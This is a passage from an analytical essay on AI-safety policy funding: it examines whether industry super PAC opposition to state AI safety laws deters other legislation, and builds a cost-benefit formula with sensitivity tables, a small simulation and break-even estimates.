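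None of this shows that anyone was frightened. The most direct evidence is a sentence in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, where Neyman reported in April 2026 that his friends who work on AI policy in Washington said the strategy was working. *The Influence Machine* later repeated the claim, citing Neyman's post for the detail that members of Congress were being advised not to take pro-safety positions. Both accounts rest on the same unnamed friends, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

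Those friends probably share Neyman's aims, and they may have heard the story from one another. Advice to avoid an issue doesn't prove that members followed it, and the report predates the primary. If the friends would have said this 80 percent of the time with real deterrence and 50 percent of the time without it, their report should raise an estimator's probability of deterrence from 50 to about 62 percent. The report deserves some weight because legislators who back away from an issue under pressure seldom admit it, so almost all available reports are secondhand.

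One member's hesitation did become public. After Leading the Future endorsed Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, she distanced herself from the group and then quickly reversed herself, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*. She may have worried about how voters would see the endorsement, and then about offending the group. Her case is evidence that the money influences politicians, but also that accepting it is politically risky.

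### Signs that the threat failed

Governors kept signing safety bills after Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Illinois is the most useful case because opponents had spent heavily there. AI and cryptocurrency groups put millions of dollars into the state's Democratic primaries in March 2026 and "lost often" (Fortune, 2026). The state still adopted SB 315, with its strict audit rules, in July.

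Illinois and the other states are still weak evidence about the effect of Bores's defeat. Much of the money in Illinois went into races for Congress, so state legislators may not have felt threatened. The timing is a bigger problem, because Connecticut's legislators had finished their bill by May, and most of the work on SB 315 probably also came before Bores lost the New York primary on June 23. Legislators in both states knew that Leading the Future was attacking him, but they didn't yet know the result.

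The result in New York made the warning less clear, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also sponsored the RAISE Act. He said on election night that he would not be "taking my cues" from either AI company, according to Fortune. A legislator could not conclude from the race that supporting a safety law loses a candidate the seat, but could still conclude that it is dangerous to be the law's best-known author. In *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, Neyman had predicted that a victory over the industry's money would encourage other legislators to sponsor similar bills and bring more people concerned about AI safety into politics. AI safety advocates lost that benefit when Bores was defeated, whether or not his defeat frightened other legislators.

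Some candidates treated the industry's hostility as an advantage. A week before the vote, Bores (2026) called Leading the Future's spending "a credential" in The Nation and compared it to the business opposition that Franklin Roosevelt said he welcomed in 1936. The White House had pressured Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. Axios reported that he criticized AI super PACs during his state senate campaign, won in June, and promised to keep working on AI.

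Days after Bores lost, Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, released a plan for public ownership and governance of AI. The New Republic says the plan goes far beyond Bores's law, and reports that El-Sayed said he was "just not afraid" of the super PACs. But reporters hear only from the candidates who are unafraid, and for each of them there could be several others who removed a paragraph about AI from their platforms.

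Advocates also tried to make the industry's support embarrassing. The Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026), an April letter from 14 organizations, urged Democratic members whom Leading the Future had endorsed to reject its help. If enough politicians come to see the money as a liability, opponents of AI safety policy will find it harder to reward allies as well as to punish critics.

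The money that Public First and its allies spent supporting Bores is another reason to doubt the threat. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Politico that Leading the Future entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it without scaring anyone much. Public First's Brad Carson called Bores's loss a tactical defeat but a strategic victory, because it had shown how much money AI safety supporters could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the industry group Chamber of Progress, replied that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed."

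Carson's argument is limited by how much money defenders have. A sponsor will feel protected only if the same help is likely next time, and nearly two-thirds of what Public First's super PACs had spent by late October went to the Bores race. They could not have defended several sponsors on that scale, and Leading the Future probably couldn't have attacked several either. But a threat can frighten many legislators at once, while defenders have to spend money each time opponents carry it out.

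Opponents can also maintain a frightening reputation by choosing easy races. CNBC reported that 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed won their primaries, with two still to vote. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026, but White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that it won all 74 races with a clear or likely favorite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White also counted nine defeats for the crypto and AI industries in the first twelve competitive races called in November. White thinks such groups have much of their influence in Congress because lawmakers fear their dominance, and that this dominance has now diminished. Politicians who pay consultants to study these records will know that the groups do worse in competitive races.

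### The dispute over a popular movement

Safety advocates might want to organize public anger if it makes the industry's money less frightening. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025 that this would do the cause more harm than good. He expects such a movement to produce a political conflict that its founders could not control. In the formula, that harm would be a positive q that comes partly from the advocates' own side.

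Leicht argues that few people will join a movement because of complicated arguments about losing control of AI, so organizers will have to appeal to people who worry about jobs, the environment or inequality. Those members will commit to simple demands, but the rules that would reduce catastrophic risk keep changing as the technology does. A movement built around stopping at the level of GPT-4, for example, would be making an unworkable demand today. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. Leaders of an AI movement would struggle to justify a similar change of direction because nobody can see the risk of a catastrophe fall, and more popular causes would take over. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with rules that do little about catastrophes.

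He also thinks organizing would damage the public support that already exists. Senators rejected the moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1 because they believed ordinary voters opposed it. If foundations had paid to organize those voters, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed them as hired protesters. Opponents would also blame research groups for whatever the most extreme activists did, especially if both had the same funders. Leicht would prefer narrow groups with their own constituencies, such as young people, workers or artists.

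The replies mostly accept that a broad movement would be unruly. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will pass some AI law anyway, and that the organized groups that take part will decide its contents. If AI safety advocates stay out of politics, he says, their concerns "will be left out." John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, says that people who insist on talking only about extinction are stuck. The article also cites a poll in which extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI, so a coalition could hardly lower its priority. Leicht concedes in the same article that insiders are bad at explaining themselves to outsiders and that he has no solution.

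Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* adds that advocates won President Biden's executive order and parts of the EU's AI Act by working quietly with officials, and that both proved fragile. Public support might have made them harder to undo. Cathy Rogers, a consultant to the research group Social Change Lab, disputes the claim that extreme activists always hurt moderate ones. The British group Insulate Britain blocked roads and was widely disliked, but Social Change Lab credits it with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, who shares one of the critics' worries, wants to avoid a partisan split like the one over climate change "at all costs."

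Events since then support parts of both positions. In April 2026 someone threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public online forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht had warned about this kind of association, but Connecticut and Illinois still adopted their laws within three months.

His prediction that other causes would take over looks better. On election night, Lasher promised to protect children, jobs and the environment, and didn't mention catastrophes. El-Sayed proposed public ownership. Voters in November acted most directly against data centers. Public anger may therefore make AI rules in general more likely to pass without improving the chances of rules on catastrophic risk. A funder who cares mainly about catastrophic risk should use a less favorable q.

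In *The Flood*, Leicht describes the alliance that defeated the moratorium as almost impossibly broad, good at blocking deregulation but hard to redirect toward anything else. Such an alliance can protect SB 53 from Congress without helping to pass similar laws in future. If the opposition's spending keeps the alliance together, q could be negative for existing state laws and positive for future ones.

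### Estimating q from what legislators do

An estimator can break the chance of a future rule into parts that are easier to observe. Suppose a legislator has a 60 percent chance of introducing a safety bill, the bill has a 25 percent chance of passing once introduced, and the final text keeps 80 percent of its original value. Multiplying the three gives an expected value of 12 percent of the bill's full value. If opposition cuts the chance of introduction by a tenth, to 54 percent, and the value kept by a tenth, to 72 percent, the expected value falls to 9.7 percent. The loss, q, is 2.3 points, or $11.4 million with $500 million at stake.

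Legislative records can supply each part, though other causes can produce the same pattern.

| What to measure | Sign of deterrence | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Fewer past sponsors return, especially those running for Congress | Their state has already passed its law |
| Bills introduced | Slower growth where opponents spent heavily | Legislators expect Congress to override the states |
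| Changes in committee | Larger cuts to duties and fines than in earlier years | Sponsors start with bolder drafts and expect to trim them |

Sponsorship is a better measure than expressions of support. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits three people at the advocacy group ControlAI with persuading more than a hundred parliamentarians to back AI safety measures publicly. That is impressive, but signing a statement requires much less of a politician than leading a fight for a bill.

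The number of sponsors can rise even if opponents' spending deters some legislators, because interest in AI is growing everywhere. Suppose the number rises from 40 to 44 in states where opponents spend heavily and from 40 to 60 in similar states where they don't. The comparison suggests that the spending deterred 16 of an expected 60 sponsors, or 27 percent.

WYSU (2026) lists Texas, Georgia, Illinois and Montana among the states where Leading the Future spent money. It also calls Florida, where the group backed a candidate for governor, a hotspot in the fight over state rules. A researcher could compare these states with others that had similar bills before August 2025. But opponents may spend in states where safety bills were already likely to advance, which would hide any deterrent effect. Legislators elsewhere also read about Bores, so bills in states without spending may have lost sponsors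 too.

Comparing individual legislators would avoid part of this problem. Leading the Future attacked Bores when he ran for Congress, so legislators who have similar ambitions have the most to fear. If they stop sponsoring safety bills while colleagues in the same chamber continue, fear of similar attacks is a likely reason. Researchers could then use anonymous interviews with legislative staff to learn about some of the bills that nobody introduced.

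These methods all measure the effect of the whole opposition, but q should include only the part that one law provoked. If three bills together provoked 40 percent of the spending, as in the earlier illustration, an equal split attributes about 13 percent to each. The RAISE Act's share of the deterrence is probably larger, because Leading the Future attacked Bores over that law.

The 2026 record slightly favors a negative q, meaning that the opposition helped the cause more than it hurt. States continued to adopt safety laws, and several candidates found it useful to campaign against the industry's money. But AI was also advancing quickly and Democrats were having a good year, so much of this could have happened without the opposition. Odds of about 60 to 40 that q is negative seem reasonable.

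The expected value of q can still be positive, because the possible harm is larger than the possible help. Deterrence is hard to see and could last for years, while one more attack adds little to existing public anger. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the opposition as a whole raised the chance of other rules by 2 percentage points and a 40 percent chance that it lowered that chance by 5. The expected q is then 0.8 points, which costs $4 million with $500 million at stake. A law responsible for 13 percent of that loss would lose about $0.5 million in value, and a law responsible for all of it would lose $4 million, far less than the $25 million in the running example.

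The state legislative sessions that open in January 2027 will be a better test, because they are the first in which most legislators will know, when deciding whether to sponsor a safety bill, that Bores lost and that the industry's candidates did badly in November.

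## How much the answer depends on each assumption

The evidence so far gives plausible ranges for some parts of the formula, but the other parts are guesses. Applying the whole formula to one illustrative state law shows which guesses matter. Benefits are measured in law-years, where one law-year is the benefit of having the law in force for one year, so v equals 1. In the running example, a law-year was worth $20 million.

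### The full calculation

With a 3 percent reversal rate and 5 more points from induced opposition, the law can expect 6.88 of its ten years in force, so it is worth 6.88 law-years. Suppose the opposition lowers the chance of other rules by 1 percentage point, and those rules are worth 50 law-years, as much as five similar laws that each last the full ten years. The campaign raises the chance of passage by 10 points. B and C are 0.15 and 0.10, the same $3 million and $2 million as before. The net value is:

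N = 0.10 × (6.88 − 0.01 × 50) − 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.39 law-years

That is about $7.8 million. The calculation is deliberately pessimistic in two places. It assumes that the law adds 5 points to its own reversal rate, although the lobbying evidence suggested that an ordinary law adds less than 1. It also sets q at 1 point, which is slightly more than the 0.8 estimated for the opposition as a whole, although one law provokes only part of that opposition.

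The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest alone.

| Input | Starting value | Where it comes from | Values tried | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δp, added chance of passage | 10 points | Invented | 5; 20 | 0.07; 1.03 |
| T, years covered | 10 | A choice | 5; 20 | 0.11; 0.70 |
| Δh, added reversal rate | 5 points | Invented, well above the lobbying evidence | 0.2; 20 | 0.56; 0.09 |
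| B, opposition's cost even if the bill fails | 0.15 | Invented | 0; 0.45 | 0.54; 0.09 |
| q, fall in the chance of other wins | 1 point | Judgment from the 2026 record | −2; 5 | 0.54; 0.19 |
| F, other wins at stake | 50 | Invented | 25; 200 | 0.41; 0.24 |
| h0, ordinary reversal rate | 3% | Historical rates, plus a judgment about preemption | 1%; 7% | 0.45; 0.28 |
| C, cost of the campaign | 0.10 | Invented | 0.05; 0.20 | 0.44; 0.29 |

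No single change makes the total negative. The total changes most with Δp, which has little to do with backlash. Even if opposition adds 20 percentage points to the annual reversal rate, bringing it to 23 percent, the law still has 3.91 law-years of value.

The size of each swing depends on the range tried as well as on the formula. The range for Δh runs up to 20 points as a stress test, although nothing in the evidence supports a figure that high. If the range stopped at 3 points, Δh would rank near the bottom of the list.

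### Break-even values

A **break-even value** is the value of one input at which the net value is zero. q has two break-even values, one for the law and one for the campaign. The law does more harm than good if q·F exceeds 6.88. The campaign breaks even at a lower q because it must also offset the 0.25 law-years in B and C. If the campaign raises the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, it offsets them only if the law is worth at least 2.5 law-years after subtracting the damage to other rules.

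| F, in law-years | q at which the law does no net good | q at which the campaign does no net good |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 27.5 points | 17.5 points |
| 50 | 13.8 points | 8.8 points |
| 100 | 6.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 200 | 3.4 points | 2.2 points |

A funder can rule out some of these values immediately. If the other rules have a 12 percent chance of adoption, as in the earlier example, opponents can't lower that chance by 13.8 points. The 3.4-point fall at an F of 200 is possible, but opponents would have to stop nearly three in ten of the rules that would otherwise pass. The largest possible fall is much bigger for rules already in force.

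The other inputs can change more before the campaign becomes a net loss. With q at 1 point and F at 50, it still breaks even if the total reversal rate is 32 percent a year, if B is three and a half times as large, or if the campaign adds only 3.9 points to the chance of passage.

### Why inputs have to change together

Raising q alone to 5 points leaves a net value of 0.19, and raising F alone to 200 leaves 0.24. Raising both gives −0.56, not the 0.04 that would result from subtracting the two losses separately, because the formula multiplies q by F.

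Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, criticize the one-at-a-time method for this reason. They treat each combination of inputs as a point in a cube. Changing one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme at once. They calculate that with ten inputs, the method leaves more than 99.75 percent of the space unexplored. The same calculation for the eight inputs above gives more than 98 percent. The method is adequate only for linear models, and the model used here isn't linear.

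The usual remedy is a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws every input at random, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. But the results are misleading if the computer draws each input independently, because v, Δh and q rise together. A stricter safety law prevents more harm, gives companies more reason to seek repeal, and alarms them more about the next bill. Independent draws will often combine the benefits of a strict law with the mild opposition that a weak one provokes, or the reverse.

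*Local Polynomial Estimation for Sensitivity Analysis on Models With Correlated Inputs* (2008) warns that results can be "highly misleading" when analysts treat related inputs as independent. *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models* reports that analysts often do so anyway because the correlations are hard to specify. Froolow, who builds cost-effectiveness models for a drug company, describes two solutions. Analysts can estimate how strongly the inputs move together and draw them from a joint distribution, or they can model the process that makes them move together. The second is more practical for AI laws because there is no data for estimating a correlation.

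Changes of government are another shared cause. Berry, Burden and Howell (2010), in *After Enactment*, suggest that Congress is most likely to end or cut inherited programs when its partisan makeup differs greatly from that of the Congress that created them. UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation* mentions a spike in the number of programs ended in President Reagan's first year. A hostile Congress could therefore threaten a state AI law and the other rules in F at once, most obviously with a single preemption bill. A funder who backs several state laws can't count on one surviving if another falls.

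### A simulation to repeat

A spreadsheet is enough for a small simulation. Each row represents one possible future and needs three random draws:

- **Strength of the final text (s).** It is 0.5, 1 or 2, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent. Set v to s and Δh to 5s points.
- **Effect of the opposition on other rules.** With a probability of 60 percent it helps them, and q is −2s points. Otherwise it hurts them, and q is 5s points.
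- **Value of the other rules (F).** It is 25, 50 or 200 law-years, with probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent.

The remaining inputs keep their starting values. The 60 percent and the effects of −2 and 5 points are the earlier judgments about the opposition as a whole, so this simulation treats the law as having provoked all of that opposition. The other probabilities and the values of s are invented, but funders do face uncertainty about a law's strength because legislators can weaken a bill late, as they did in New York.

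The possible values are few enough to calculate the results exactly, and 10,000 random rows should estimate the chances of a loss to within about a percentage point. The last column shows the results if v, Δh and q each get their own draw of s.

| Result | One shared draw of strength | Three independent draws |
|---|---|---|
| Average net value | 0.40 law-years | 0.44 law-years |
| Chance that the campaign does net harm | 10% | 16% |
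| Value of perfect information | 0.065 law-years | 0.080 law-years |

Independent draws make the campaign look better on average but riskier. The average rises because strong laws no longer always face the fastest repeal, and the risk rises because some rows combine a weak law with the damage a strong one would do. The true values probably lie between the columns, since a mostly symbolic law can provoke a fierce reaction.

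The value of perfect information is what a funder would gain, on average, by learning every input before deciding, because the funder could then reject the campaign in the losing cases. Drawing the inputs independently overstates this value by about a fifth. Alarid-Escudero, Knudsen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterization and Valuation of the Uncertainty of Calibrated Parameters*, found an error of similar size in a model of colorectal cancer screening, where ignoring correlations raised the value of perfect information from $653 to $809.

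Every losing row is one in which the opposition hurts other rules and F is 200. The probability of that combination is 40 percent times 25 percent, and both figures were assumed, so the resulting 10 percent is not a finding about AI politics. The simulation is still useful because it shows that the danger comes from this combination and hardly depends on how strong the law is.

Smoother distributions would look more realistic without adding evidence. Analysts typically use a beta distribution for a probability, because it stays between 0 and 1, and a lognormal distribution for a quantity that must be positive, such as F. Neither suits q, because q can be negative.

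A simulation also cannot show that the formula itself is wrong. The charity evaluator GiveWell notes in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) that the results reflect only uncertainty in the inputs that somebody chose to model. If opponents mainly used lawsuits that stopped enforcement without reversing the policy, more draws would not uncover this. Saltelli and colleagues add that an honest simulation can produce an inconveniently wide range, which tempts modelers to narrow the inputs until the result looks better. An advocate could eliminate every loss from this simulation by lowering the top value of F from 200 to 50.

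Picking the campaign with the highest estimated net value adds another bias, because that campaign is more likely than the others to be one whose backlash the funder underestimated. To guard against this, Noah Haber proposed that GiveWell rank programs by a low percentile of their simulated results, such as the 20th. In the simulation with shared strength, using the 20th percentile would lower the campaign's value from 0.40 to 0.16 law-years. GiveWell prefers to adjust doubtful inputs skeptically at the start, and argues that also using a low percentile would correct for the same doubt twice.

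### Short timelines

Someone who expects AI to become either very dangerous or safely controlled within a few years should use a short T. In the next table, F is 5 law-years for each year covered, so that the other rules are counted over the same period as the law. The break-even values leave out B and C.

| T | Expected years in force at 3% | At 8% | Share lost to induced opposition | Break-even q |
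|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.87 | 2.67 | 7% | 17.8 points |
| 5 | 4.64 | 4.12 | 11% | 16.5 points |
| 10 | 8.64 | 6.88 | 20% | 13.8 points |
| 20 | 15.04 | 9.98 | 34% | 10.0 points |

Over a short horizon, repeal matters less but delay matters more. If opponents postpone another state's law by two years, that state loses 20 percent of the law's value over ten years but 67 percent over three. A funder with short timelines should therefore worry less about Δh and may need a higher q.

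Changing T without reconsidering v can give a misleading answer. At three years, with v still 1, the campaign's net value is roughly zero, because the benefits shrink but B and C don't. But if the same danger is concentrated in three years instead of ten, each year of protection and each year of the other rules is worth 3.3 times as much. The net value is then 0.59 of the original law-years, higher than in the ten-year case.

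According to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs' *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a guide for US agencies, analysts should cover only the period for which they can reasonably predict the future. For AI, that is a reason to be wary of the 20-year row.

### If opposition helps, or would have come anyway

There is some reason to think that q is negative. Alex Bores said that the spending in his race "really served to elevate the issue of AI," according to Bot Mutiny. White found that in the first twelve competitive races called in November, crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million backing the losing side and $28.3 million backing the winning side. But *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, by Neyman, credits the crypto network Fairshake's campaign against Katie Porter with scaring Congress into opposing crypto regulation, and that kind of fear can persist after an election in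 which the super PACs do badly.

Even if q is −2 points, advocates shouldn't welcome opposition. With F at 50, the benefit to other rules adds 0.10 law-years to the campaign's value, while faster reversal and B subtract 0.33. With F at 200, the benefit rises to 0.40, so provoking opponents on purpose would increase the campaign's value under the formula. Doing so would be reckless with only 60 percent confidence in the sign of q, because the same F would make the loss severe if the sign were wrong.

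If donors would have given the money anyway, some of the costs may still apply. Suppose Leading the Future would have existed without this law but targets it once it passes. The law still faces an 8 percent reversal rate and is still worth 6.88 law-years. Only q·F and B disappear, so the net value rises from 0.39 to 0.59. It would reach 0.76 only if nobody used the money against this law. Money spent attacking one law also can't be spent attacking others, so q could even be negative.

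### What survives repeal

Companies may keep the safety practices they adopted to comply with a law even after it is repealed. If a quarter of the law's yearly value continued after a reversal, the law would be worth 7.66 law-years instead of 6.88, and the loss from the extra reversals would be a quarter smaller.

Assuming that companies would keep a quarter of the value for the rest of the decade is probably too generous. Freitas-Groff guesses, with much uncertainty, that company policies don't last as long as laws. If companies kept half the value for two years after a repeal and then stopped, the law would gain only about half a law-year. It would gain nothing if legislators replaced it before companies had to comply, as they did in Colorado. The estimate should also exclude anything companies would have done without the law, since v never included it.

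### Discount, model or threshold

A flat percentage discount is the simplest way to subtract backlash. Neyman, for example, subtracted 10 percent for opposition spending. GiveWell makes similar adjustments for charities. For a campaign to distribute bed nets in Uganda, it subtracted 33 percent for the effect on other funders' spending, with a range of 14 to 58 percent between its 25th and 75th percentiles. Stating a range like this takes little effort and makes the guess easier to challenge.

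For the law above, the formula implies a discount of 43 percent of the campaign's value before subtracting the backlash term and the campaign's own cost. If Δh is 0.2 points and q is 0.1, which is closer to the evidence for an ordinary law, the discount is 19 percent, nearly all of it from B. If q is 5 points and F is 200, the discount is 153 percent. Someone choosing a discount by feel is unlikely to consider one above 100 percent, so that method almost rules out a harmful win by assumption. Choosing by feel is adequate for a small donation, or for quickly sorting many proposals, when little besides the bill is at stake and the benefits are several times the costs.

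Modeling provoked opposition takes more work than applying a flat discount, but it can change the advice about which law to support. Suppose a draft that is twice as strong doubles v and Δh but multiplies q by five. With F at 50, the stronger law is worth 8.7 law-years after subtracting damage to other rules, and the weaker one 6.4. With F at 200, the stronger law is worth 1.2 and the weaker one 4.9. A flat discount would favor the stronger law in both cases. A model is therefore worth building for a large campaign, or when advocates can still choose between drafts.

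The threshold test requires judging only whether q could plausibly exceed its break-even value. Regulators use the same approach for benefits they can't measure. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, describes a federal rule requiring rear cameras in cars. On most reasonable assumptions, the rule's measurable benefits fell at least $200 million short of its costs. The government adopted it anyway because it judged that other benefits, such as sparing parents the anguish of killing their own child, were worth more than the difference. To discipline such judgments, Sunstein recommends looking for upper and lower limits, comparing similar cases that already have a value, and otherwise stating what would have to be true for the benefits to justify the costs. The ceiling on q is one such upper limit.

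Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad*, replies that analysts who can't estimate a quantity may be no better at judging its limits. They tend to dismiss disasters that haven't happened yet, and the test can mislead when there is a small chance of a result far beyond the threshold. Suppose F is 200 and includes many laws already in force, so the campaign breaks even at a q of 2.2 points. Suppose also that there is a 90 percent chance that q is 0.5 and a 10 percent chance that the law sets off a federal override, which makes q 35. Then q is very probably below 2.2, but its average is 4.0, so the campaign loses value in expectation. The funder should compare the threshold with the average, including the disaster, rather than with the most likely value.

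With that correction, the threshold test is best done first. If even a pessimistic average for q is well below break-even, a flat discount is good enough for the rest. If the plausible averages fall on both sides of break-even, the funder needs a model. The effort should also match the stakes, as it does in federal rulemaking. Agencies must do a formal uncertainty analysis only for rules with more than $1 billion in yearly benefits or costs. For smaller rules, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs accepts a best estimate with a high and a low scenario.

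### The measurement that would change most

*Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* recommends choosing which inputs to research by the value of information on each. Research is worth paying for only if some result would change the decision, so the input with the largest swing isn't always the best one to study. Better knowledge of Δp would move the total most but would be very hard to get.

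If F is large, q is the backlash input most worth measuring. Suppose the funder has settled on an F of 200 in the simulation with shared strength. The campaign is then worth 0.92 law-years on average if the opposition helps other rules, and −0.65 if it hurts them. Learning which is true before deciding whether to fund the campaign would be worth 0.26 law-years, or about $5.2 million in the running example. At the earlier rate of $5 of averted harm per dollar, that would justify spending up to about $1 million on a study that answered the question with certainty, and less on a realistic one. At an F of 50, the campaign is worth funding either way, so the study would be worth nothing. The funder should therefore settle F first, mostly by listing the other rules and deciding how much each is worth.

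The study would compare the sponsorship and introduction of safety bills in the 2027 state sessions. If F is 200 and each rule in it has a 12 percent chance, the campaign breaks even when opposition to this one law cuts introductions by about 18 percent. If the law provoked half of all the opposition, introductions would have to fall by about 37 percent in total. If it provoked only 13 percent, as in the equal split among three bills, they would have to fall by more than 100 percent, so the campaign would have a positive net value whatever the study found.
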